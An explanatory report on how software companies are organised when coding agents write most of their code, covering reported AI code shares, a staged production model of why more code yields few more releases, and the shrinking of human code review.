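# How companies are organised, and how their goals are carried out, when AI agents write most of their software

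## How a software company works, and what agents take over

A software company turns a business aim into a working program and then keeps it working, often for many years. Writing the code is only one part of that job. Software engineering became its own discipline after the "software crisis" of the late 1960s, and it runs from goals and requirements through design, coding and testing to operation and later changes (Schieferdecker, *When Digitalization Transforms Itself*, 2026).

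Until recently, people did nearly all of this work. In some companies, coding agents now write most new code, while people decide what to build, check the result and take responsibility for it. A coding agent is an AI system that takes a software task, edits files, runs tests and returns a finished change with little step-by-step direction.

### One feature from start to finish

Suppose an online shop lets its business customers use programs to place orders, and one customer's faulty program starts sending thousands of orders a minute. The site slows down for everyone. The business aim is to keep the shop open to all its customers, so a product manager, the person who decides what a product should do, chooses to cap the number of orders each customer can send per minute.

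The product manager writes a ticket, an entry in the company's task tracker that describes one piece of work. A good ticket contains a specification, which states what the work must achieve and must not do, and may include tests. For the order cap, the specification might require the system to refuse excess orders with a clear message and never lose an order it has accepted. An engineer takes the ticket, chooses a method and writes the code, along with tests that run the code and check that it meets the specification.

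When she thinks the work is finished, she opens a pull request, a set of code changes submitted for checking before it joins the main code. Automated tests run on it. Next comes code review, in which a person or an AI system inspects the pull request before the company accepts it. Here the reviewer is a colleague, who may ask why she chose this limit rather than a higher one, or notice that the count could miss two orders arriving at the same instant. Once he approves, the change joins the main code, and some days later the team publishes a release, a version of the software that users can get.

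Maintenance comes next and can go on for years. The cap might block a large customer whose orders are legitimate on the busiest day of the season. The engineer on call gets an alert, raises the cap, and writes a new ticket to have the cause fixed.

Companies divide these duties in different ways, and in a small firm one person may hold several of them. A common arrangement in a larger firm, before agents, looked like this:

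| Step | Who decides | Who does the work | Who checks | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business aim | Executives | Executives and product managers | Chief executive or board | The executive in charge of that business |
| Ticket | Product manager | Product manager, with advice from engineers | Engineering manager | Product manager |
| Code | Engineer, within the team's rules | Engineer | Engineer, with her own tests | Engineer |
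| Pull request and review | Reviewer | Engineer and reviewer | Reviewer and automated tests | Engineer and reviewer |
| Release | Engineering manager | Engineers who run the systems | Testers | Engineering manager |
| Maintenance | Engineering manager | Engineer on call | The team, after the event | The team that owns the code, and its manager |

Much of this checking relies on a person who is still around after writing the change. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026), a proposal from the software company JFrog for recording what coding agents do, describes how this works. A commit, which is a saved set of edits, carries its author's name. The reviewer can question a colleague who will still be there later, and the system that stores the code can refuse a change until it has been reviewed. When an agent writes the change, the reviewer has nobody to question once the agent's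 session ends.

Kainan and Hershman illustrate their proposal with this kind of order cap. In their invented record, a ticket asks for the cap and three agent sessions produce one commit, all in just under 20 minutes. The record names an accountable owner and a reviewer, who are the same employee. The ticket, the commit and the review are all still there, but no second employee checks the work. Kainan and Hershman do not report a system in operation. A company could end up with this arrangement without anybody choosing it, because the employee who directs the agents did not write the code and so already feels like a reviewer.

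Agents also change how specifications and tests are used. In Schieferdecker's account, a specification that once described the system for engineers and their tools now also guides the agent, which derives a plan, code and tests from it and checks its results against it. Tests used to come late, as a check on finished code, but the agent now uses their results during the work to choose its next step.

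### Layers, decisions and two meanings of "agent"

The people who do all this are organised in a hierarchy. A management layer is one level of managers between the chief executive and the people or agents who do the work. A manager's span of control is the number of subordinates who report directly to them. For a given number of engineers, a wider span means fewer layers. With a span of eight, the chief executive directs 8 managers, who direct 64 more, who direct 512 engineers, so there are two management layers. With a span of 23, one layer would be enough, because 23 managers could direct up to 529 engineers.

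Decision rights determine who may decide what. A reviewer can block a pull request but cannot cancel the project, and a product manager can choose a feature but may have no say over exactly when it is released. People escalate a problem when it goes beyond what they know or may decide, passing it up to someone with more knowledge or authority. Accountability is the duty of a named person or body to explain an outcome and bear its consequences, and it can rest with a manager who did none of the work.

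Economists have long used the word "agent" for a party who does work for another, called the principal. A chief executive is an agent of the shareholders, and an engineer is an agent of the company. The principal faces two problems. The agent usually knows more about the work, and may want something different, such as an easier week or a larger bonus. The principal can watch more closely or pay for results, but watching takes time, and pay that depends on one result draws effort away from everything else. A coding agent earns no salary and, as far as anyone knows, doesn't want an easier week. Employees who assign it tasks still have at least the first problem, because they see the results but little of how the agent produced them.

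### Three ways of using AI to write code

Autocomplete is the oldest of the common methods. The tool suggests the next few words or lines while the engineer types, and she accepts or rejects each suggestion. Early chatbots also wrote a little code at a time. People at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models and the coding agent Claude Code, used them between 2023 and 2025 to produce short snippets, which they copied into their text editors, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. An engineer who works like this still reads every line as it arrives and is clearly the author of the code.

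A second method is to supervise an agent as it works. The agent edits whole files and runs the code while the engineer follows along, answers its questions and corrects it. This is very common. A study by Anthropic covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026, and reports average use of 20 hours a week. But supervision takes up human time. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* cites Anthropic's figures for its own staff, which show that agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input, and that the work of setting up, directing and supervising AI grew from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026.

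The waiting largely disappears when an engineer delegates the whole task and gets back a finished pull request. She sees her instructions and the finished change, but may see none of the steps in between. The agent may have passed some of those steps on to other agents. Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer who oversaw the work estimated that a person would have needed four years to do it. This is one engineer's estimate and a flattering example, but the company would probably never have given the job to a person.

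Agents also take on maintenance. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs at Anthropic, an engineer gave Claude some text and access to the machines. In about two hours, Claude found the obscure debugging setting responsible and confirmed a fix. Anthropic estimates that such a job usually takes two to three days.

Anthropic compares the tasks it gives Claude with the stages of a human career. A beginner repairs a broken export button. A more experienced engineer works out how to investigate why the network slows down under heavy load, and finds the cause. The most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter. Claude handles the beginner's tasks and has quickly moved into the experienced engineer's. Its success rate on the most open-ended problems reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, but another copy of Claude judged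 what counted as success, so the level should be treated with some caution. Anthropic says large gaps remain in Claude's ability to choose goals. Agents have therefore taken over much of the coding and a good part of the repair work, but far less of the work of deciding what to build.

### How much of the code agents write

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told investors in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code. The share was 50% by the autumn of 2025, and in April 2026 he put it at 75%. Kainan and Hershman quote him as saying that engineers then approve this code. The share of Anthropic's merged code written by Claude rose faster, from a low single-digit percentage before Claude Code appeared in February 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026.

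Each company that reports such a share chooses which code to count as AI-written and which to include in the total. Anthropic explains in a footnote that it counts lines merged into production code that its records can attribute to Claude. Its leaders have publicly put the share at 90% or more because they include scripts and experimental code. The lower figure may be too low, since the records miss some of Claude's lines and the rest of the code includes lines that other programs generate automatically. These figures are compatible with the ones Fortune (2026) reported in January: a spokesperson's range of 70% to 90% for the whole company, about 90% for Claude Code itself, and 100% from the Anthropic engineer Boris Cherny for his own work.

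Pichai doesn't say whether Google counts lines, characters or whole changes, or whether a suggestion that an engineer accepts and then rewrites still counts as written by AI. According to Kainan and Hershman, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in April 2025 that AI had written 20% to 30% of the code in some of the company's repositories. Fortune gives the figure as about 30% of the code at Microsoft, which drops the lower end of the range and the limit to some repositories. Google's 75% and Anthropic's 80% are therefore not enough to conclude that the two firms are nearly level.

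Outsiders who measure AI's share also count different things. A study in *Science*, described by Fortune, examined Python functions on the code-hosting site GitHub and found that AI had written about 29% of those from the United States. It covers one programming language and code on one site, so it doesn't show what happens inside Google. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude Code produces 2.6 million commits a week, or 4.5% of all public commits on GitHub. By mid-2026, GitHub was processing 275 million public and private commits a week. If both figures describe the same weeks, Claude Code's commits are less than 1% of that total.

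A high AI share also does not mean that people have stopped writing code. In the second quarter of 2026 the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Suppose she merged 100 lines a day in 2024, nearly all her own, and now merges 800. If Claude wrote 80% of them, the remaining 160 are more than she used to write. If it wrote 90%, the remaining 80 are fewer. Some of the remainder is generated automatically, and one Anthropic employee reports having written no code by hand for about five months, so hand-written code may well have dropped, but the share alone is not enough to tell. Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, and finished releases have risen much less than code has.

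Google, Microsoft and Anthropic all sell AI coding tools, and each reports the share of its own code written by AI without the data an outsider would need to check it. The rise within one company is better evidence than any comparison between companies, if the company kept its counting method the same.

### The work that Claude "leads"

In September 2026 Anthropic published a broader measure, its R&D Automation Index, which covers AI research and development, not only code. The index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, which Raj describes in *AI is now building AI*. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL3 AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of the work under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", and can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led less than 1%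 of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and no area Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the company based the index on internal work records, including Slack messages. Anthropic's own models made the ratings. Anthropic concedes that no standard method exists and that using AI to judge AI's work carries a risk, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. If the models give AI too much credit, 26% is too high. That bias would less easily explain the rise from under 1%, unless the method or the rating model changed between the two months.

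The index is useful mainly because the share of code written by agents can overstate how independently they work. Agents can write four fifths of the lines while people still direct most tasks closely, as seems to have been the case at Anthropic in mid-2026. Even so, agents' working hours at the company exceeded those of humans for the first time in March 2026, and by August about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform.

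METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, followed in November with an outside examination, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had extensive access to the company and could publish its highest-level conclusions freely. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. METR adds that much of this evidence allowed several plausible interpretations. Everyone outside Anthropic and METR still has to take most of the evidence on trust.

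Some companies have begun to reorganise around agents without waiting for better figures. They have to decide how to structure a firm in which agents do most of the production, including how many people, managers and layers it needs and who may decide what. They also need to know whether a finished pull request still serves the original business aim after that aim has passed through a ticket and an agent's session.

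## Why much more code yields only a little more finished software

A company that reorganises around coding agents has to know which parts of its work they will multiply. At Anthropic, the amount of code has risen far more than the number of finished releases, and developers elsewhere have had a similar experience. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) explain the gap with a model in which software passes through a series of stages and people still do much of the work at the later ones. They test the model on data from more than 100,000 developers.

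### Six stages from a line of code to a release

The six stages are lines of code, files, commits, pull requests, projects and releases. Each stage combines the output of the one before it, so lines become files and files become commits. A stage's output depends on both what it receives and the effort that people or tools add there. For example, somebody has to fit lines into a working file before they are useful, and somebody has to decide that approved pull requests are fit for users before they become a release.

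Demirer and colleagues write that effort as

e = B·w + min(a, φ·r)

Here w is the effort a person spends producing output directly, and B is the factor by which AI multiplies that effort (B is 1 without AI). The second term covers output that AI generates, where a is the amount generated, r is the human effort spent reviewing it, and φ is the amount that one unit of review can clear. "Min" means the smaller of the two quantities in the brackets.

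AI can enter this expression in three ways. Under augmentation, the engineer does the work herself but gets more done, so B rises above 1. Under partial automation, the agent does the work, but its output counts only after a review, so φ is above zero but finite. If φ is 4 and an engineer has one hour for reviewing, the company gets only four hours' worth of coding, even if an agent hands her forty hours' worth. Under full automation, φ grows without limit, and all of the agent's output counts without review.

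The tools differ in which stages they affect and how much of the work they do. Autocomplete helps people write lines of code and leaves the other five stages to them. A supervised agent partially automates the writing of lines and files, and helps the engineer with commits and pull requests, for instance by summarising the changes. An agent given a whole task can produce everything up to and including the pull request. In the model, none of these tools affects the last two stages, projects and releases.

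### How much of a gain gets through

Let x be what arrives from the stage below and y the output of the stage in question. The model combines x with effort e in a standard economic formula:

y = [α·x^ρ + (1 − α)·e^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of x. Now suppose AI multiplies x by a factor A while e stays as it was. Dividing the new y by the old one gives the factor by which the stage's output grows:

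[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

- A is the gain at the stage below, so A = 10 means ten times as much output.
- θ measures how strongly the stage depends on what comes from below. If x rises by 1%, y rises by about θ times 1%.
- σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can stand in for the other. When σ is large, plenty of code can make up for scarce review. When it is close to zero, the stage needs both in nearly fixed proportions.
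- ρ is σ rewritten in a form that suits the formula. It is negative whenever σ is below 1.

Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. If θ is 0.5, a value chosen for illustration, and agents produce ten times as much at one stage, then A^ρ is 10^−3, or 0.001, and the bracket comes to 0.5 × 0.001 + 0.5 = 0.5005. Raising that to the power −1/3 gives 1.26, so the next stage produces 26% more. With 1.26 as the new A, the stage after that produces only 10% more.

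Writing even more code hardly helps. As A grows, A^ρ approaches zero and the formula approaches (1 − θ)^(1/ρ), which with these numbers is again 1.26. An agent that wrote unlimited code at no cost would raise the next stage's output by the same 26% as one that wrote ten times as much.

This ceiling is very sensitive to σ. With θ still at 0.5, unlimited input from below can double a stage's output if σ is 0.5 and multiply it by eight if σ is 0.75. If σ is 1 or more, there is no ceiling. The argument therefore depends mostly on whether people's effort at the later stages is so hard to replace with more code.

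Economists call this the weak-link argument, after the chain that is only as strong as its weakest link, and they also apply it to whole economies. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, observes that computers invert matrices very fast, but people still decide which matrix to invert. He concludes that growth will accelerate only once machines take over the vast majority of the weak links.

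### What happened to developers who adopted the tools

To measure the gains, Demirer and colleagues combined public GitHub records with Microsoft's internal data on the use of its Copilot tools. In a matched event study, they compared each developer's weekly output before and after first using a tool with that of a similar developer who never adopted it. The comparison developer also had to be active on the matching date, because people tend to pick up a new tool when they are busy anyway. They took the comparison developer's data from exactly one year earlier, because by 2025 many apparent non-users were probably using AI without leaving a public trace. A comparison within the same year would have hidden part of the effect.

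The table gives the percentage gains 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, when the first burst of experimenting is over. The predicted gains are calculated by applying the formula upwards from autocomplete's gain in lines of code, using the best-fitting values of θ and σ.

| Stage | Autocomplete, measured | Autocomplete, predicted | Supervised agents, measured | Delegated agents, measured | All three added up (rounded) |
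|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | starting value | 741% | 658% | 1,630% |
| Files | 51% | 54% | 187% | 52% | 290% |
| Commits | 36% | 30% | 109% | 34% | 180% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 19% | 65% | 72% | 150% |
| Projects | 14% | 13% | 26% | 14% | 50% |
| Releases | 10% | 9% | 20% | no estimate | 30% |

The best-known results are the cumulative ones in the last column: 180% more commits, 50% more projects and 30% more releases. They add up the gains from all three kinds of tool, for a developer who has gone from using no AI to using all three. For supervised agents alone, the gain is 741% in lines of code and 20% in releases. The 741% and the 30% are not comparable, because the first covers only supervised agents and the second covers all three kinds of tool.

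Adding the columns also gives only rough totals. The autocomplete figures come from people who subscribed to Copilot in 2022 and had been making about 18 commits a week, while the people who took up agents in 2025 had been making about six. Delegated agents' commits count towards the 180%, but these agents add nothing to the 30% because they cannot publish releases themselves. The gap is still very large if we leave delegated agents out of both figures, with commits rising by about 145% and releases by 30%.

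The estimate of σ comes from autocomplete alone. Autocomplete directly affects only the first stage, so every gain further up must have passed through the chain. Demirer and colleagues looked for the values of θ and σ that best reproduce the five gains above the first, and found θ ≈ 0.75 and σ ≈ 0.25. The fit is good except at pull requests. But it uses only five data points and assumes the same two values at every stage, and the economists call their production function highly stylised and their evidence suggestive.

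Setting θ to 0.75 raises the ceiling for one stage from 26% in the worked example to 59%. Over the whole chain, however, unlimited lines of code would still raise releases by only about 9%. Autocomplete's measured gain was 10%, so on this model faster writing had already delivered nearly everything it could by 2022.

Supervised agents did better than that because they also help at later stages. If they had only written lines of code, the model would predict about 32% more commits, but the measured increase is 109%. Delegated agents raise commits by only 34% but pull requests by 72%. An agent that opens its own pull requests starts at a later stage, so its work passes through fewer human stages before reaching the user.

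### More apps, but no more use

A release that nobody installs adds little, so Demirer and colleagues also looked at app stores. New apps for Apple's phones numbered 30,000 to 50,000 a month from 2023 to early 2025 and reached about 100,000 a month by April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to about 13,000. A long decline in new apps in Google's store stopped and partly reversed. SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, showed no acceleration.

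In the three stores with usage data, the total ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months were flat or falling. During 2025, the share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%, and the share of Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

The extra apps may be poor, or they may be good but go unnoticed because people have only so much time to look for new software. The data do not distinguish between these explanations, and some of the apps may need longer than three months to find users. The study covers neither business software nor programs that companies write for their own use, so its findings may not apply to firms that sell to other businesses.

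### How far to trust the estimates

Developers chose when to start using these tools, and some may have adopted an agent because they expected a busy spring. But the output of adopters and their matched developers followed the same path before adoption. Demirer and colleagues also ran the same test on two products without AI. Subscribers to GitHub's paid plan showed no lasting gain. Adopters of Docker, a tool for packaging software, made about 23% more commits in the long run, compared with 109% for supervised agents. Even if the whole Docker effect came from busy people picking up new tools, most of the AI effect would remain. Using a comparison group from a year earlier still has a drawback, because anything else that raised coding activity between the two years would count as an effect of AI.

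The estimate for releases is the least certain. It can include only developers who had published a release shortly before they adopted the tool, which leaves 2,800 of the more than 17,000 Claude Code users in the study. Their releases rose by 29%. The separate estimates for GitHub's own supervised agent and OpenAI's Codex are close to zero.

All the figures are also averages of individual percentages, so developers who initially produced little count as much as those who produced a lot. If one developer goes from 2 commits a week to 4 and another from 50 to 55, the average gain is 55%, but together they produce only 13% more. With supervised agents, commits rose 217% among the least active quarter of developers and 62% among the most active quarter. A company that employs mostly full-time engineers can probably expect a gain closer to 62%.

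Lines of code and releases are both imperfect measures of output. Agents tend to write wordy code, which inflates the number of lines and makes the first drop look steeper than it is. Releases vary in size. A team that publishes every second Friday will publish 26 releases a year whether each one contains three new features or thirty, so some of the missing gain may be in larger releases, which a count of releases would not show. The study's only evidence on quality is ratings and downloads.

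Demirer and colleagues calculate the ceilings by assuming that people put the same effort into later stages as before. In practice, an engineer who saves a morning of writing code can spend it on review, so a real company can exceed these ceilings. They acknowledge that the assumption is a simplification, which they made because the full problem has no neat solution.

### One company's attempt to double its output

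GitHub data show little of how an organisation copes with the extra code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the internal records of a mid-sized company that sells customer-support software to other businesses and has several hundred engineers. In June 2025 its chief technology officer emailed the engineers, telling them to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company paid for the tools and set no limit on their use, so He and colleagues regard it as close to a best case.

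The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached its target in the tenth month. Active developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests each per month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The company's own measure, which counts merged pull requests and includes engineers who produced none, rose by a factor of 2.31.

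Part of that rise might have happened without AI, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, then subtracted the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same over those months. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started and kept rising as she used the tools more. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at the level of use in April 2026. The email made little difference beyond prompting people to adopt the tools.

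The direction of this result is more certain than its size. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet started, give average gains of 14% and 18%, but neither is statistically significant at the usual level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that builds over time. Developers also chose how heavily to use AI, and productive engineers may use it more because they have more to do.

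People here do not seem to have cut their work into smaller pieces to meet the target for the number of pull requests, since the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. New features and bug fixes increased more than pull requests as a whole, and extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The researchers could not measure what the added code was worth, because they had no records of releases or of the problems customers reported. Merged pull requests are the fourth of the six stages. If the values fitted to autocomplete held at this company, which nobody has tested, 2.09 times as many pull requests would produce about 26% more releases.

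The gains differed greatly between newer and older repositories. In those created since 2022, adopting AI raised output by 44%. In older ones, the estimated gain was 12%, too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The average gain is therefore a poor guide for a company with fifteen years of accumulated software. Spending on Claude Code also rose, from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, and the cost per pull request rose more than tenfold.

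It is not clear why the gain builds up. Demirer and colleagues followed the earliest users of Claude Code and saw the effect jump when Anthropic released a better model, Opus 4.5, in November 2025, so they credit the models more than practice. But their attempt to separate the two failed, because a fictitious model release dated August 2025 appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones. The difference matters to managers because practice takes months and stays with the staff who have it, whereas competitors can buy a better model the day it appears.

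### Where the work piled up

Pull requests at the company grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times. The load per reviewer doubled. Automated reviewers did much of the extra work, and the share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%.

The number of pull requests with no human review grew much more than their share did. Before the target, about 11 of every 100 pull requests had no human review. By the end, the organisation was producing 310 pull requests for every earlier 100, and about 99 of those had none. Much of the remaining human review was thin. The share of pull requests on which a reviewer wrote at least one comment fell from 39% to 21%, while the share approved without comment stayed at about half. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month both before and after,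 so people's capacity for careful review barely changed while the number of pull requests tripled.

Review also became slower for the changes that still received it. Among pull requests that received a substantive human review, the slowest tenth used to take at least about 63 hours from first commit to merge. That threshold peaked at 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. The company's overall times recovered because more changes skipped human review. He and colleagues found that AI-written changes took about 20% longer from first human review to merge than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month.

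*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) seems to contradict this, as it found that pull requests from all the agents it examined merged faster on average than human ones. But it compares simple averages, which are affected by the choice of task, and people may well give agents, especially Codex, small, well-defined jobs that merge quickly whoever writes them. Even so, pull requests from four of the five agents drew more comments than human ones.

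Review has become thinner at more than one company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the repositories of 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. Human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell for every type of pull request, including those with no trace of AI. Pull requests with traces of AI were typically about 8 percentage points less likely to get a human review, but the gap disappears after weighting by contributor, so much of it may come from a few people who submit many pull requests.

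### What becomes scarce

In the worked example, ten times as much code raised the next stage's output by 26%. Under the production formula, doubling the effort at that stage as well raises its output to about 2.5 times the original level. Once code is abundant, the stage's output grows almost in proportion to the effort people put into it, and one more reviewer adds more than any amount of further code. The stage after that then becomes the bottleneck, and its output rises only 23% unless it also gets more effort.

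For the online shop that wants to cap its customers' orders, agents could write five versions of the cap in an afternoon. People still have to decide whether the largest customers deserve a higher limit, make sure the system never loses an order it has accepted, and judge whether to release the change before the busiest weekend of the year. These tasks used to be a small part of a job that was mostly writing code, but in a company with agents they are most of the job and determine how quickly the rest gets done. He and colleagues therefore advise companies to plan their capacity for review as carefully as their capacity for writing code, and to decide in advance which changes may skip human review.

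A company short of reviewers can slow its agents down, find more reviewers, or release work that nobody has checked. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that many firms will skip the check, because cheaper computing lowers the cost of automating a task, while the cost of verifying the result depends on scarce experts and on how long mistakes take to show. For some tasks, a proper check may be technically possible but cost more than it is worth. The model of Demirer and colleagues leaves this choice out because it counts unreviewed AI output as nothing, but a real company can release that output to customers, including any faults.

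### Will agents take over the later stages too?

The gap between code written and software finished may be temporary. Agents went from writing lines of code to writing whole pull requests within about three years, and they could take on releases next. There is good evidence for this trend. Demirer and colleagues say that the bottleneck is moving to later stages of the work and that the gap may narrow. The people in their study adopted agents in 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. At the company with the doubling target, automated review went from covering a small minority of pull requests to covering most of them within months.

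Some teams have already gone further. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a product that a team at OpenAI built over five months without writing any code by hand. People directed the work, and the agent, Codex, wrote the code, tests, documentation and internal tools. The team estimates that this took about a tenth of the time needed to write the code by hand. The estimate is the company's own, for a product that at that point had internal users and a group of outside testers. The software was also new, and the doubling study found the largest gains in new software.

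With the formula's fitted values, an unlimited supply of pull requests would raise releases by at most about 32%, because two human stages remain. Automating projects as well would raise the limit to 59%. The limit disappears only when agents take over the last stage. Jones expects the same pattern for the economy, with modest gains for a long time and large ones near the end. Several years of small gains in releases would therefore be poor evidence that large ones will never come.

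Much of the disagreement between economists and AI optimists is about how soon automation will remove the bottlenecks that limit growth. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes it largely to the weight economists give to those bottlenecks. His main example is Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), from which he takes a forecast that AI will have raised output by about 4% by 2040. In that paper's fastest scenario, the economy is growing at 13% a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor, replying to the paper in *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), expects at least 30% because he thinks automation will reach the remaining tasks sooner, but data from 2025 cannot settle what will happen in the 2030s.

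For a software company, the reply has two weak points. First, an agent that publishes releases by itself does not give customers more hours in which to try them, and evidence from the app stores suggests that this limit already matters. Second, full automation in the model means that the work no longer needs review, but a company can also just stop reviewing, and a chart of merged pull requests would look the same in both cases. At the company with the doubling target, about a third of pull requests ended up with no human review, and the rates of reversed changes and follow-up fixes did not get worse. This is mildly reassuring, but these measures miss defects that nobody has found yet and code that slowly becomes harder to change. The company may have automated part of its checking, or it may only have postponed it.

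## How software is checked when people no longer read all of it

Human code review finds bugs, spreads knowledge among engineers, keeps the code consistent and ensures that a second person has agreed to each change. When a company lets changes through without human review, AI reviewers, tests and careful releases can replace some of this, but each misses certain kinds of error, and several can miss the same one.

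### What a reviewer did besides finding bugs

Formal code inspection dates from 1976, when Michael Fagan described a process at IBM that included planning, preparation, inspection, rework and follow-up. The process could take up to 3% of a project's total effort. Most companies now use a lighter version, like the review of the order cap.

This lighter review finds fewer bugs than many people assume. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) cites research at Microsoft in which most review comments were about style, small improvements and questions about intent. Another paper about Microsoft concluded that reviews "do not find bugs", meaning deep errors of logic, and that they were mainly useful for sharing knowledge and keeping code easy to maintain.

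At the online shop, the colleague who reviews the order cap learns that it exists and where to change it, so he can raise the cap if it blocks a large customer while its author is on holiday. He may also ask her to use the shop's standard error message, which customers' programs already recognise. Once he approves, two people have agreed that the shop will refuse some orders, which gives the company some protection against a careless or dishonest engineer even if the reviewer finds nothing wrong.

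### Which of these functions an AI reviewer keeps

Enforcing standards is the part of code review that suffers least when people stop reading all the code. Automatic tools were checking layout and style long before coding agents existed, and AI reviewers can also check names and documentation.

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI reviewers in 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects. In more than 95% of their comments, the AI agents proposed an improvement to the code or reported a defect. Human reviewers did both too, but 31% of their comments on human-written code were questions about what the change was for or why the author had made it that way. In another 4% to 6%, they shared knowledge, for instance by pointing to an existing file that showed how the project handles a similar case.

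Developers adopted 16.6% of the code changes that AI agents suggested and 56.5% of those that people suggested. But the agents made 88,011 suggestions and the people made 25,673, so each group contributed roughly 14,500 adopted changes. Developers did not adopt the agents' other 73,000-plus suggestions, though some of those may have been correct, since a developer can fix the same problem in another way. The adopted AI suggestions also increased the code's length and complexity more than the adopted human ones did.

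Code review now does less to train engineers. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), Newman, Bird and colleagues interviewed 24 developers and surveyed 2,590 at a large multinational software company. Of those asked, 62% agreed that reviews felt less like mentoring than before AI-assisted coding, and 19% disagreed. A smaller share, 43%, agreed that review had become less useful for keeping up with the codebase, and 38% disagreed.

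If only an AI system reviews a change, no second person has agreed to it. Often the company does not get a second opinion either. Zhong and colleagues found 928 conversations in which an agent reviewed agent-written code, and in 94% of them the agent was reviewing its own work.

It is hard to tell how often a second person still reviews agents' code. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that in public GitHub projects, the share of merged agent-written pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, close to the share for human-written ones. The trend was the opposite at the company with the doubling target. However, the human reviewer is often the developer who gave the agent the task. Agents' pull requests get more independent review than human-written ones if that developer counts as an independent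 reviewer, and less if she doesn't. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports that people reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, but fewer than 30% of those from contributors who run fleets of agents.

### How much a team can read

The share of changes that a team can read is easy to calculate:

share read = (reviewers × minutes each has per day) ÷ (changes per day × minutes per review)

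The median respondent in the survey by Newman and colleagues spends 6 to 10 hours a week on review. At eight hours a week, each reviewer has 96 minutes per working day, so ten reviewers have 960 minutes. If a careful review takes 30 minutes, they can read 32 changes a day, so they can read every change from a team that produces 30.

If agents raise the number to 90 a day, the team can read 36% of them. To read them all, the team would have to increase each reviewer's time on review to four and a half hours a day or cut the average review to less than 11 minutes. Changes may also get larger. In the survey, 60% of respondents said they now saw oversized pull requests more often, and 13% said less often. If larger changes raise the average review to 45 minutes, the share the team can read falls to 24%.

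Of the respondents who were asked, 68% said AI had made their reviewing faster. But developers who used AI for review had slightly more trouble keeping up than those who did not, perhaps because people turn to AI reviewers when they are already overloaded.

### The argument for ending human review

Monperrus, a researcher at KTH in Stockholm, concludes that companies should stop requiring human review for most changes. He argues that agents can serve every purpose of review at lower cost, including spreading knowledge, because they can write explanations and documentation whenever a change is merged. He calls having people review all the code that agents write a dead end, because reviewers cannot keep up and will miss some errors when they read only the changed lines, so approval becomes a formality. He also argues that review is no longer worth the time it takes, since developers at large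 organisations spend 10% to 15% of their time on it while agents leave fewer and fewer defects for people to find.

He proposes that an independent agent review agents' code and that people step in when that agent is uncertain or the risk is high. The proposal is less radical than the title suggests, since people would still approve new architecture and regulated code for which a named person must be legally responsible.

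The argument about capacity is convincing, and the thin reviews at the company with the doubling target support it. The claim that agents can serve every purpose of review is much weaker. Much of the evidence for it comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents fix problems that somebody has already described, whereas a reviewer has to notice problems unprompted. And if the main value of human review was shared knowledge, as the Microsoft research suggests, an agent that matches people at finding defects replaces the less valuable part. Explanations that agents write at merge time help share that knowledge only if people read them. Monperrus admits that informal conversation between colleagues is at risk, and recommends pair programming and mentoring to preserve it.

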